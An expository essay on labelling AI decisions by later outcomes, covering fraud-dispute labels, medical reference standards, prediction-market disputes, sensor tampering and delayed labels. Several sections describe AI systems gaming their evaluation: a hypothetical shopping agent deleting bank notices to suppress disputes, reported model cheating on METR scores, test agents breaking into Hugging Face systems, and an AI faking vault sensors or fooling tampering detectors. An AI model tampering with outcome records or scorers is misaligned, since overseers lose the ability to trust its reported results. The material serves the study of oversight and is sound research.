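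Disputes also miss fraud. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, described an unusually large example in its *Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010), which asked a judge to shut down an alleged fraud ring. The ring had charged more than 1.3 million cards since 2006, usually once each and for no more than $10. It used over a hundred fake companies, whose telephone numbers were dead or led to a recorded message. The FTC believed that many cardholders never noticed the charge and that the vast majority gave up without asking their bank to reverse it.

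ITBusiness.ca's *Millions plundered from unsuspecting consumers in online credit card fraud* reports that, by the agency's count, cardholders noticed 78,724 of 1.35 million charges, so about 94% went uncontested. If a bank had labelled these payments by dispute, its training data would have contained about 16 thefts marked "genuine" for every one marked "fraudulent". The thieves chose amounts that people would overlook, so the 94% gives an idea of how badly dispute records can fail when a fraud is designed to avoid disputes, but it isn't a guide to card fraud in general.

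The bank could have corrected most of those labels later. Once investigators learn that a merchant never existed, the bank can label every charge from that merchant as fraud, whether or not the cardholder complained. A criterion can include this rule in one sentence, as long as the bank has kept the merchant's name with each label.

A company should also record where each label came from. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, explain that online businesses often take their fraud labels from investigators and sometimes from card issuers' notices. If a company stores both in a single column called "fraud", it can't later separate the human labels from the outcome labels or find out which kind was wrong more often.

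### "No cancer found" and "benign"

Medical researchers face the same gap between a concept and its record when they measure a test's accuracy. They compare the test with a reference standard, the method they agree to treat as correct. For a suspicious spot on a mammogram, this is usually a biopsy. Researchers can't justify taking tissue from hundreds of healthy women to confirm that harmless-looking spots are harmless, so they follow these women instead. If nobody finds cancer within a set period, such as two years, researchers count the spot as benign.

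Suppose a scan-reading program examines 1,000 women and marks 100 of them as suspicious. Biopsies find cancer in 40 of the 100. Over the next two years, doctors find cancer in five of the other 900. The study will report that the program caught 40 of 45 cancers, or 89%. But if three more women had slow-growing tumours at the time of the scan that were not found until the fourth year, the program caught 40 of 48, or 83%. A longer follow-up would have included those three. It would also have included some tumours that began after the scan, which no program could have detected.

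The 40 cancers that the biopsies confirmed raise a different problem, because some tumours grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever knowing about them. Doctors call the discovery of such a tumour overdiagnosis. The pathologist is right to label it cancer, but the label is wrong if it is used to predict that the tumour will harm the patient. After a surgeon removes the tumour, nobody can observe what it would have done. Researchers can only estimate how common overdiagnosis is across large groups, for instance by comparing the number of cancers that doctors find over many years in screened and unscreened people.

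The right outcome depends on the decision it will inform. Two years without change is a sensible definition of "benign" for a radiologist deciding whether a patient can stop coming for extra scans. A health service deciding whether to screen women at all should look at deaths, because a program that found many harmless cancers would score well when checked against biopsies without saving any lives.

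### Ambiguous questions and Zelensky's suit

Forecasting platforms have rules for outcomes that fit no category. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, for instance because news reports conflict. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, for instance because a statistical agency has changed its method. Neither result affects anyone's score. The same distinction would help a bank decide whether to improve its records, if many payments are ambiguous, or its criterion, if many are annulled.

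One alternative to discarding an unclear case is to have somebody rule on it. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes both approaches and points out that an arbiter's decision may be hard to predict. Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council, which can be a single person, in advance for its most important questions. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends a third option, resolving the question to a probability such as 75% "yes". A bank could do this with a disputed payment and train its model on the 75%, but someone would still have to choose the number.

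In 2025, bettors on the website Polymarket fought over the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", though the facts were hardly in doubt. The market opened on 22 May. In late June, the Ukrainian president went to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, as 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* recounts. A Polymarket account run by community members announced that he had worn a suit.

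The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July, and that other users disputed this. The dispute then went to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed results, and those with more tokens at stake have more votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that about 93% of the voting power in the last round went to "no suit". The market closed at "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

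Everyone had seen the same photographs. The losing side argued that enough reputable newspapers had called the outfit a suit, and some accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. But UMA had already ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. Tim Craig of DL News quotes the defence that UMA's voters have a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules because the system's long-term health depends on it. He also lists earlier disputes, including a $7 million market on a Ukraine-US minerals deal that resolved to "yes" although there was no official agreement.

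A definition of "suit", such as a matching jacket and trousers, might have prevented the argument. Adding detail can reduce disputes about meaning, but each detail can also make the criteria depart from what people wanted to know. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* notes that on Metaculus, where criteria are detailed, the official answer sometimes differs from the common-sense one because of what most people consider a technicality.

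The accusation of manipulation, true or not, is also relevant to the last row of the table, because a decider who gains from one of the answers will attract suspicion even if she is honest. At a bank, that rules out the team that built the fraud model as the decider.

### The judgment that remains

This stage requires judgment even in projects meant to avoid it. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events using only articles from before a cutoff date, and rewarded it according to what happened afterwards. They describe the outcomes as labels that require no annotation, but they used a second language model to read the later news and decide whether each event had occurred. They discarded the cases that the second model could not resolve with high confidence.

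The labels were good enough to learn from, as the trained model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Because Turtel and colleagues trained only on events with a clear result, we can infer little from their success about questions like the one on Zelensky's jacket.

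The judgment that remains is usually easier than the original one. Finding out whether a court has ruled takes less skill than predicting the ruling. An investigator who reads a cardholder's complaint doesn't need to understand how a criminal took over her shopping agent. This is the main advantage of waiting when people cannot follow an AI system's actions, provided they can recognise the result.

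### Labels that no event settles

Some results never become recognisable in this way. Suppose an AI system summarises a company's annual report for small investors, correctly stating that sales rose by 12% but leaving out that profits fell by half. Two people can study the report, the summary and the next year's share price and still disagree about whether the summary was misleading. Neither a fall nor a rise in the price would settle the question.

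The observed outcome also doesn't show whether a decision was fair. If a bank refuses a loan partly because of the applicant's postcode, and she borrows elsewhere and repays on time, the bank learns that it misjudged the risk, but not whether it was fair to use her postcode. Using it could have been unfair even if she had defaulted.

A common remedy is to substitute a question that has an answer. Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. Anyone will be able to look up the score, but analysts at Freedom House, which publishes the report, set it by judging how free each country is. Forecasters are therefore predicting the analysts' judgment of a related matter.

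The later reactions of the people affected might serve as the outcome, since reactions are events and these people know things that an outsider doesn't, such as what they took a sentence to mean. The company that makes the summaries could fix a criterion in advance. A month after publication, it would show the full report to 200 readers of the summary and label the summary misleading if more than half said it had given them a wrong idea of the finances of the company it described.

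This is better than one reviewer's guess on the first day, but it has serious weaknesses. Readers who made money on the shares will probably be more forgiving than readers who lost money, so the same summary could get different labels in different markets. People who never learn what the summary left out won't object, like the cardholders who overlooked a $9 charge. If the AI system also answers readers' complaints, training on their reactions may teach it to soothe readers, which would improve the labels without improving the summaries.

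The people affected may also disagree with each other. Applicants the bank accepted may find its use of postcodes fair, and those it refused may not. Somebody has to decide whose reactions count and how many objections make a decision unfair. That choice is already a judgment about fairness, and waiting for the reactions does not make it easier.

A narrower test can often settle part of the question. The company could ask people, straight after they read the summary, whether profits rose or fell. If 70% answer "rose", most readers have a false belief. The company should also ask people who have read nothing, because if 65% of them guess "rose", the summary did little to create the error. With both figures, it can record how far the summary changed people's beliefs about profits. Whoever sets the standard must decide whether an omission that leaves most readers with a false belief counts as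 misleading even if they already held that belief.

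## Protecting the sensors and records that report the outcome

A precise resolution criterion is of little use if somebody can falsify the record it refers to, as seems to have happened in Paris in April 2026. The betting site Polymarket takes bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris, and it was settling them with readings from a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April the station's reading reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to the station data in The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The reading had also jumped by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April.

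Each jump set the day's high, so people who had bet on an improbably warm day won money. Reports differ on how much they won. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* gives $14,000 for 6 April and $20,000 for 15 April. Gazzetta.gr's *Γαλλία* says one user staked $119 on the evening of 15 April and won $21,398. dev.ua's *Criminals likely made tens of thousands of dollars at Polymarket* says three accounts won more than $280,000 that evening. Most of the reports give the smaller sums, but these may cover only the most conspicuous bets.

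The suspected fraud came to light because outsiders were watching the weather data. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed the first jump the same evening. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies insurance policies that pay out on weather readings, also reported odd data to Météo-France, the national weather service. He pointed out that humidity plunged at about the same time as the temperature rose on 15 April. Relative humidity falls when something heats the air without adding water, so a source of heat near the instruments is a better explanation than a faulty thermometer. A warm, dry wind could have the same effect, but the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that neighbouring stations recorded no such change.

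Many people suspect that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer to heat a weather station's thermometer and rig bets on Polymarket. The sensor is on a public road, where it is easy to reach (Engadget, *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, 2026). Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. The investigation was open on 23 April, and there appear to have been no reports of an arrest or charge since. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, 2026), though the order may have been unrelated to the thermometer.

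Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April but did not reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea. Anyone who uses its results as labels will still find a high of 22°C for 15 April. Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo* says that the market's probability for that temperature rose from 0.1% to 95% within half an hour. A forecasting model that also gave 0.1% would get a Brier score of almost 1, the worst possible, even though its forecast of the weather was probably good.

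Some records are easier to change than a thermometer reading. According to The Straits Times, an Israeli journalist says Polymarket users pressured him to alter a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. In November 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said somebody had made an unauthorised edit to its online map of the war in Ukraine. The edit showed a Russian advance in Myrnohrad, and Polymarket was using the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture the town.

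### Why a known record invites tampering

Anyone who reads a good criterion learns which record will settle the case, and when. A tamperer can use this to work out which record to alter and how long they have to do it. The operator can't keep the choice of record secret from everyone, because people have to agree on it before they know what the record will show.

Waiting for the outcome also gives an attacker more time to tamper with the record of it. If a bank allows 120 days for a dispute, a thief who has taken over a customer's email account has four months to intercept the bank's messages and reply that the purchase was genuine. Someone could also bribe or mislead an investigator who labels the payment on the first day, but would have much less time to do it.

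Some criteria are easier to manipulate than others. A daily maximum is especially fragile because one false reading at any time of day can change it. If Polymarket had used the highest hourly average instead, a reading 5°C too high for 12 minutes would have raised that hour's average by only 1°C, to about 17.9°C, which is still below the afternoon's temperature. *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026) reports a similar change in August 2026, when Polymarket began to settle bets on seven cryptocurrencies by their average price over a period of time to limit manipulation. Averaging makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out, since someone could still tamper with a thermometer for an hour.

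Critics of the move to Le Bourget complained that it changed nothing, because the bets still depended on one provider of data. Polymarket could have used the median reading from a published list of five stations, which a tamperer could usually control only by heating three of them on the same evening. Drawing one of the five at random after the day was over would be less effective. Someone who heated one station would succeed only 20% of the time, but at the payout reported for 15 April, that would still bring in about $4,280 on average for a stake of $119.

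### How many good records are false

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 flagged cases turn out badly, and somebody disguises half of those as good outcomes. The record then shows 975 good outcomes, of which 25, or 2.6%, are false. The false share rises quickly as bad outcomes become more common. If 400 cases turned out badly and somebody disguised half, 200 of the 800 recorded good outcomes would be false, or 25%. An operator who thinks flagged inputs are unusually likely to go wrong should therefore put less trust in records of good outcomes for those inputs.

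Adding sensors can help if the operator records a good outcome only when all of them report one. Suppose there are three sensors, a tamperer has an even chance of fooling each, and fooling one makes it no easier to fool the others. The chance of fooling all three is then one in eight. About six of the 50 bad outcomes would pass as good, and 0.65% of the good records would be false. The sensors would also disagree in about 38 cases, which would warn the operator that something was wrong.

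This benefit disappears if one act fools all three sensors. When that act works half the time, 25 bad outcomes pass as good and the share of false records returns to 2.6%. The sensors also never disagree, so the operator gets no warning. For example, one hairdryer would heat three thermometers in the same box, and anyone who controls the computer that relays pictures from three cameras could alter all of them.

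Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. The last two rows of the table assume that a tamperer can fool every sensor at once in 10% of bad outcomes and, in the other 90%, has a 50% chance of fooling each sensor independently. As before, 5% of cases turn out badly.

| Number of sensors | How the tampering works | Share of good records that are false |
|---|---|---|
| One | It succeeds half the time | 2.6% |
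| Three | It succeeds half the time with each sensor separately | 0.65% |
| Three | One act fools all three, half the time | 2.6% |
| Three | One act fools all of them in 10% of bad outcomes; otherwise as in the second row | 1.1% |
| Ten | One act fools all of them in 10% of bad outcomes; otherwise as in the second row | 0.53% |

Going from three sensors to ten roughly halves the error, but adding more would never bring it below 0.52%, because the sensors share a weakness. The operator would do better to add one sensor that the same trick can't fool. For a bank, a dispute file and a phone call to the cardholder are less independent than they look, because both depend on the cardholder noticing the charge, and a thief who controls her phone can interfere with both.

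These calculations require a guess about how often tampering succeeds. The operator can get a better figure by checking a random sample of the records that report a good outcome another way, such as by visiting the vault. If 2.6% of these records are false, checking 100 will find at least one false record about 93% of the time. If only 0.65% are false, the chance falls to about 48%, so finding no false records in a sample of 100 would not show that the records are reliable.

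### Tampering by outsiders and by the system itself

If someone tampered with the Paris thermometer, they did it to win a bet, and the false labels were a side effect. Outsiders like this usually tamper where they can make money, so an operator can look for them by asking who gains from each result. In the Paris case, betting on the two suspicious days was more than double the usual volume for April, according to The Straits Times. If the police catch the outsider, or the operator moves the sensor behind a fence, the record becomes reliable again.

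The problem is worse when the system being labelled can influence the record. Suppose an AI shopping agent can read and delete its user's email, and its developer trains it to keep disputes low. An agent that deletes the bank's notices about bad purchases will score better, because the customer won't dispute a charge she never sees. Training will then favour deletion even if nobody planned it and the agent has no concept of cheating. The bank's dispute file would contain fewer complaints but show no sign of tampering.

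Each round of training would also make this problem worse. A bettor who heats a thermometer spoils the label for one day, but a developer who counts missing complaints as good outcomes in training teaches the next version of the agent to delete more notices. He may also give the agent more purchases to handle because its figures have improved.

Current AI systems already exploit the way people score them. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it estimated 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest, so anyone who accepted the recorded scores without checking for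 cheating could badly misjudge the model's abilities.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This happened during a test, where a scorer marks the work, so we can't infer from it how often a system would interfere with a bank's records over several months. But an operator who gives such a system access to the outcome records can no longer assume that it will leave them alone.

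An operator may also face both kinds of tampering at once. The AI guarding the vault may have to protect the cameras from robbers. A rule that penalised the AI whenever anyone attacked a camera would punish it even when it defended the camera successfully. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that methods that look for signs of attempted tampering may not distinguish an attack that the AI defeated from one that succeeded.

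### Sensors the system does not know about

The Paris readings looked suspicious partly because they differed from those at other stations. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines whether extra sensors would also work against a very capable AI. ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. The post describes ways each proposal could fail but does not estimate how likely they are, so it gives a bank no reason to abandon checks that work against thieves. It is more relevant to someone who wants a guarantee.

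One proposal is for the vault's owners to install extra cameras and microphones, never ask the AI to predict their readings, and show the readings only to the people who decide whether the diamond is safe. A bank could similarly call a random sample of customers who had disputed nothing, using phone numbers that shopping agents cannot reach. If 100 such calls turned up five fraudulent payments, the bank would know that its dispute file was missing a lot of fraud.

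This works only while the AI fails to account for the extra sensors. It might notice the new cameras, or guess their positions from what the owners have done before. It could then predict every reading, including the hidden ones, and work out what a person would conclude from them. If the owners use the hidden readings to train a reporter, the component that answers questions about the diamond, they may get a better human simulator instead of an honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center adds that the AI would not need to know for certain which sensors exist. If it was unsure whether a microphone was there, it could predict what the microphone would record and assume that a person would hear it.

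The owners could make the sensors harder to anticipate by choosing their types and positions at random. This protects against a disguise prepared before installation, but an AI that searches the building afterwards could still find and tamper with each sensor.

Installing sensors at random could also provide examples for training a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People could then use the model to predict the readings of hundreds of sensors they never installed, such as what a thermal camera in the north-east corner would have shown at midnight. A disguise that worked on the real cameras might not work on all of these hypothetical ones.

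Every sensor in the model's training data really existed, so nobody knows how the model would treat one that did not. If the model can detect that there is no camera in the north-east corner, its default prediction may be for a case where somebody has typed a description of a non-existent camera into the data. That prediction could provide little information about the diamond. Making the model predict as if the camera existed might not help either, since its predictions could become very strange when it has strong evidence that there is no camera.

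A correct prediction could also mislead people. If the AI would have found any camera in the north-east corner and fed it a false picture, then the correct answer to "what would this camera have shown?" is the false picture. The Alignment Research Center also imagines tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes so convincing that no possible sensor would reveal the change. If someone broke a fake egg, the machines would make the cracking sound and produce a yolk. This is far beyond what any AI can do now, but it shows why adding sensors cannot guarantee protection against every conceivable system.

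### Investigating after the event

An operator who waits for an outcome can also run new experiments after the AI has finished acting. The owners of the vault might ask a second AI to help them check whether the cameras are wrong. For instance, it could guide them through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty.

The experiment will fail if the first AI has also tampered with the equipment that the owners use to carry it out or record its result. The AI's need for working sensors and machinery may not prevent this. It may have built other tools for itself, or altered the video so that the picture looks innocent to a person while the file still contains the information the AI needs.

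The second AI may also be a problem. If the owners reward it for exposing tampering, it could propose an experiment that creates false evidence of tampering and makes an honest system look guilty. The owners could allow only experiments simple enough for them to understand, but they would then have only simple experiments with which to expose a very capable manipulator.

The owners could instead judge evidence of tampering by how many steps it took to produce. Exposing real tampering might take fewer steps than faking evidence of it, so alarming results from a short experiment would be a bad sign. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample. Suppose faking evidence from scratch takes about 200 steps, and exposing a disguise takes N steps if the first AI spent 10N + 100 steps on it. A disguise that took 200 steps can then be exposed in 10, far fewer than faking the evidence would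 take. But a more thorough disguise that took 3,100 steps needs 300 to expose, which is more than faking would take, so the owners could no longer distinguish it from a case in which nothing had happened.

### Looking for tampering inside the model

If the sensors all agree and no experiment helps, the AI itself may still contain evidence of the outcome. To predict what the cameras will show after a complicated plan, a model may first have to compute whether the diamond will still be there. In 2023, Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research tested whether they could extract that information from a model trained only to predict the sensor readings.

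The researchers divided their examples into two sets. In the trusted set, the actions are simple enough for people to know that the sensors are right. In the untrusted set, some readings are false and nobody knows which. For a bank, checked records of ordinary payments would be the trusted set and flagged payments the untrusted one. The task is to separate real successes from fakes among the untrusted cases where every sensor reports a good outcome. They kept the true answers out of the training but used them to decide which methods to feature, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

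The code version of the vault uses 29 easy templates for actions, which never lead to a successful disguise, and 76 hard ones. A program combines these into a few moves by an AI that protects the diamond and a few by a robber. The training data contains 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples. In 40% of the untrusted examples, the diamond is there and all three measurements are good. In another 10%, all three are good but the diamond is gone, so one in five of the untrusted records with three good measurements is false.

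Roger and colleagues built three other datasets to see whether a method that works on the vault works elsewhere. The table compares all four.

| Dataset | Measurements | A fake success | Result of the new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code version of the vault | The greatest shine and hardness in the vault, and its printed description | The diamond is gone but all three measurements are right | Four methods beat the simple ones |
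| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines transactions | The AI forges the website and the transactions, and imitates voices on the phone | Three methods help, but none comes close to the ceiling |
| Edited texts | Whether the text contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Unrelated edits happen to add all three | Two methods help, but fall short of the ceiling |
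| Computer programs | The results of 5 to 10 tests | The program passes every test but is wrong | No improvement |

The dataset of stories comes closest to the problem of labelling an AI's actions by their outcome. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the stories and ended each one before the AI carried out its plan. It then answered questions about what an auditor would find and whether the money would really be in the account. The dataset's ground-truth labels are therefore GPT-4's judgements about imagined events.

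In the edited texts, an AI follows a list of instructions such as "if the text is technical, add some anger". The question is whether the condition in the last instruction was true. If it was, the AI should have added the three things the researchers measure, but earlier instructions can add similar things. Roger and colleagues admit that this setup is artificial.

One program is supposed to add two numbers, and its tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. A program that ignores the second number and doubles the first passes both tests.

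The method that did best overall uses failed disguises to find successful ones. If the shine measurement indicates a diamond but the hardness measurement doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, to distinguish these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones. They then applied the probe to cases in which all the measurements indicated a diamond, hoping that successful disguises would produce internal states similar to those of failed ones. The method needs several sensors and some failed disguises, because if one act always fools every sensor, there are no disagreements to learn from.

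Of the other three methods, one trains a probe to distinguish good outcomes in the trusted set from apparently good ones in the untrusted set, in case fakes look stranger than real successes. Another removes the part of the model's internal state that predicts whether all the measurements will be good, so the probe has to rely on something else. The last retrains the model to predict the overall result but leaves out the untrusted cases in which every measurement was good, so that the model does not learn to count fakes as successes.

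Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen real success as more likely to be real than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. They treat the score of a probe trained on the true answers as a ceiling. On the vault, the probe for failed disguises scored 0.93, the one for strangeness 0.91 and the retraining method 0.89. The researchers write in one place that four methods came close to the ceiling and in another that none did.

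Even an imperfect score can be useful if the operator can spare some good examples. Roger and colleagues used only the distribution of the probe's scores to set a cut-off meant to let through 5% of the fakes, and it let through 3.8%. If the same cut-off also threw out half of the real successes, the share of fakes among the remaining good records would fall from 20% to about 2%. A bank with plenty of flagged payments might accept that loss, but one with 40 a month might not.

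The best method, a probe, stopped working when the researchers added a statement to each story about whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe seemed to learn whether the auditor would notice tampering instead of whether any had taken place, and these differ when the tampering is skilfully disguised. The failure was not inevitable, because some versions scored between 0.9 and 0.95 when the researchers trained the whole model from scratch on the same evidence. However, the researchers had to know the true answers to discover that the probe had failed.

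The Alignment Research Center gives another reason why failed disguises may be a poor guide to successful ones. Some tampering may work only if every step is right. In the Center's extreme example, an AI commits to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. Any small mistake then leads to no tampering, so people never see a half-finished disguise that they could learn to recognise.

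In the 2023 experiments, Roger and colleagues wrote the disguises themselves or had GPT-4 write them, and the examples stayed fixed. Nothing in the experiments adapted to evade detection, whereas an AI trained against a detector could gradually learn to avoid it. The largest model they tested the detection methods on had 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even then. They expected their simple methods to fail seriously in some important cases, and recommended tests in which an AI has something to gain from tampering and researchers try to train it not to.

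If detection became reliable, outcome labels would be useful for many tasks. Roger and colleagues give the example of AI systems that run a power plant, where the operators want the plant to generate electricity but an AI could hack the meters or buy electricity elsewhere and resell it. People can observe all of this fairly quickly if nobody interferes with the measurements. They would learn much less about an AI that does scientific research if nobody can judge its ideas until the whole problem is solved. Roger and colleagues expect overseers to rely on consequences that appear soon after an action, perhaps within a week in most cases, much sooner than a card dispute or a second scan.

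## How long to wait, and what to believe meanwhile

Even if nobody tampers with the record, the outcome may take months to appear in it. Researchers use the term "verification latency" for the time between a decision and the arrival of its label. Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022) point out in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* that this delay varies from case to case and is unknown in advance, and that a label may be out of date when it arrives.

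*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured the delay in a working card-fraud system, from the first fraudulent payment on a card to when the card was blocked. Only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were within a week to ten days. Cardholders sometimes report other frauds weeks later. These figures mix human labels with outcome labels, because investigators confirm many frauds before the cardholder complains. They also leave out undiscovered frauds.

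A bank that relies on disputes has to wait longer. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts the time labels take to mature at 120 to 180 days for payments, 12 to 36 months for loan defaults, and months to years for medical outcomes. A lender that adopts a new model in January 2027 may therefore not know until 2030 how well it judged its first applicants.

### When silence becomes a label

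Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* that labels for frauds arrive quickly, but most labels for genuine payments arrive only when a fixed period ends.

Silence becomes better evidence as time passes. Let p be the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and F the share of those frauds that cardholders have reported by a given day. The chance that a payment nobody has disputed is fraudulent is then

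p × (1 − F) / (p × (1 − F) + 1 − p).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 flagged payments are fraudulent and cardholders have reported 60 of them. That leaves 940 undisputed payments, of which 40, or 4.3%, are fraudulent. The table continues the example with an invented reporting curve and adds a second case in which half of the flagged payments are fraudulent.

| Days since the payment | Frauds reported so far | Chance that an undisputed payment is fraud, if p is 10% | The same, if p is 50% |
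|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 4.3% | 29% |
| 30 | 85% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 60 | 89% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| 120 | 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

In this example cardholders never report 10% of frauds, so however long the bank waits, the chance that an undisputed payment is fraudulent can't fall below 1.1%, or 9.1% if half the payments are fraudulent. The last 90 days of waiting reduce that chance very little. A bank could provisionally label a payment "genuine" if nobody has disputed it after 30 days, and correct the few labels that later disputes contradict.

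When most victims never notice the charge, the absence of a dispute is very weak evidence that a payment was legitimate. In the fraud ring that the FTC described, cardholders left about 94% of the charges uncontested. At that rate, a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent still has a 9.5% chance after the dispute period ends without a dispute.

To use the formula, a bank has to estimate how quickly reports arrive and how many frauds are never reported. It should estimate the speed only from payments old enough for the full period to have passed. If it started collecting data 20 days ago, every delay it has seen is shorter than 20 days, and it will conclude that cardholders complain quickly. It can estimate the number of unreported frauds from the random calls to silent customers described earlier. Both estimates may be wrong for purchases by shopping agents, because a customer who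 didn't place the order herself may take longer to notice it.

### Training before all the labels have arrived

Advertisers want to know which ad clicks lead to a sale, but a sale may come milliseconds or months later, according to *Display advertising* (2017). A click with no sale so far is like a payment with no dispute so far. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) proposed a way to learn from such cases, and later methods build on it.

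His approach trains two models together. One estimates the probability that a click will ever lead to a sale, and the other estimates how long the sale will take. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the company then keeps only the first model.

Applied to payments, p is the probability that somebody will eventually dispute the payment, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the daily rate at which those disputes arrive. The probability that nobody has complained after t days is

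1 − p + p × e^(−λt).

Training fits p and λ to all the payments so far, both disputed and undisputed. If disputes take ten days on average, 37% of them are still to come after ten days. A payment with a 10% chance of being disputed then has a 93.7% chance of having no dispute yet, so the absence of one lowers the model's estimate only a little, whereas a naive method would have labelled the payment definitely genuine.

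The formula assumes that reports arrive at a steady rate, which may be wrong for card fraud if customers complain when they read their monthly statement. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead estimates the distribution of delays from the data. Neither method can find frauds that nobody reports, because in the data they look exactly like genuine payments.

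*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes a simpler method that some advertising systems use. They enter every case as a "no" on arrival and add a second copy marked "yes" if a sale follows. The model can learn from new cases at once, but it learns too low a rate because the original "no" entries stay in the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent and all 100 are eventually reported. The training data will then contain 1,000 entries marked "genuine" and 100 marked "fraudulent", so the model learns a fraud rate of 9.1% instead of 10%. If half the payments are fraudulent, it learns 33% instead of 50%. The bank can correct this by dividing the learned probability *p* by 1 − *p*, but only after the late copies have arrived.

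### Scoring a model while outcomes are pending

The bank also has to decide whether to keep using its fraud model in the meantime. A score based only on payments that already have labels can be badly misleading. Ten days after the 1,000 flagged payments in the example, the only labels are 60 disputes. Every labelled alert was therefore correct, so the model appears never to raise a false alarm.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, count each pending case at its predicted probability. Suppose a model has flagged 100 pending payments as fraud, each with a 60% probability. The bank provisionally counts 60 correct alerts and 40 false ones, then replaces each estimate with the real label when it arrives. If only 20 of the payments turn out to be fraudulent, the provisional count of correct alerts was 40 too high.

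Prati and de Faria therefore first adjust the model's probabilities to fit the labels that have already arrived. If only 20% of the payments with a score of 60% turned out to be fraudulent, they treat a pending payment with that score as 20% likely to be fraudulent.

This adjustment, called calibration, made an enormous difference in one of their tests. They took 284,807 card transactions and hid most of the labels for payments that the model had called fraudulent. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, and which is 1 for a perfect model. The true score was 0.012. With the model's own probabilities in place of the hidden labels, the estimate was 0.95, because those probabilities agreed with the model's decisions and made nearly all of them look right. With calibrated probabilities it was 0.011.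 (The hidden labels in this test never arrived, but late labels cause the same error until they do.)

Calibration did not fully solve the problem. When Prati and de Faria also delayed the remaining labels, the calibrated estimate of F1 was about two thirds too low. In a separate simulation, every label eventually arrived, but labels for positive cases, such as frauds, took longer. The estimated share of positives that the model caught was almost exactly right on average when they used only the labelled cases, but 5.5 percentage points too high after the correction.

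This method is weakest on flagged inputs. Calibration needs labelled cases that resemble the pending ones, and the alarm means the bank may have none. If the model gives a shopping agent's payment a 4% chance of being fraudulent, the bank can check how often human shoppers' payments with that score turned out to be fraudulent, but that is weak evidence about agents. The bank can recalibrate for agents only once enough of their earlier payments have outcomes.

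Castellani and colleagues fill in a pending label from the most similar labelled cases, giving more weight to recent ones. In their tests this worked better than a method that relied on the current model's predictions, they think because those predictions become unreliable when conditions change. The labels in those tests came from simulated experts who answered late. A completely new kind of payment may also have no similar labelled cases to use.

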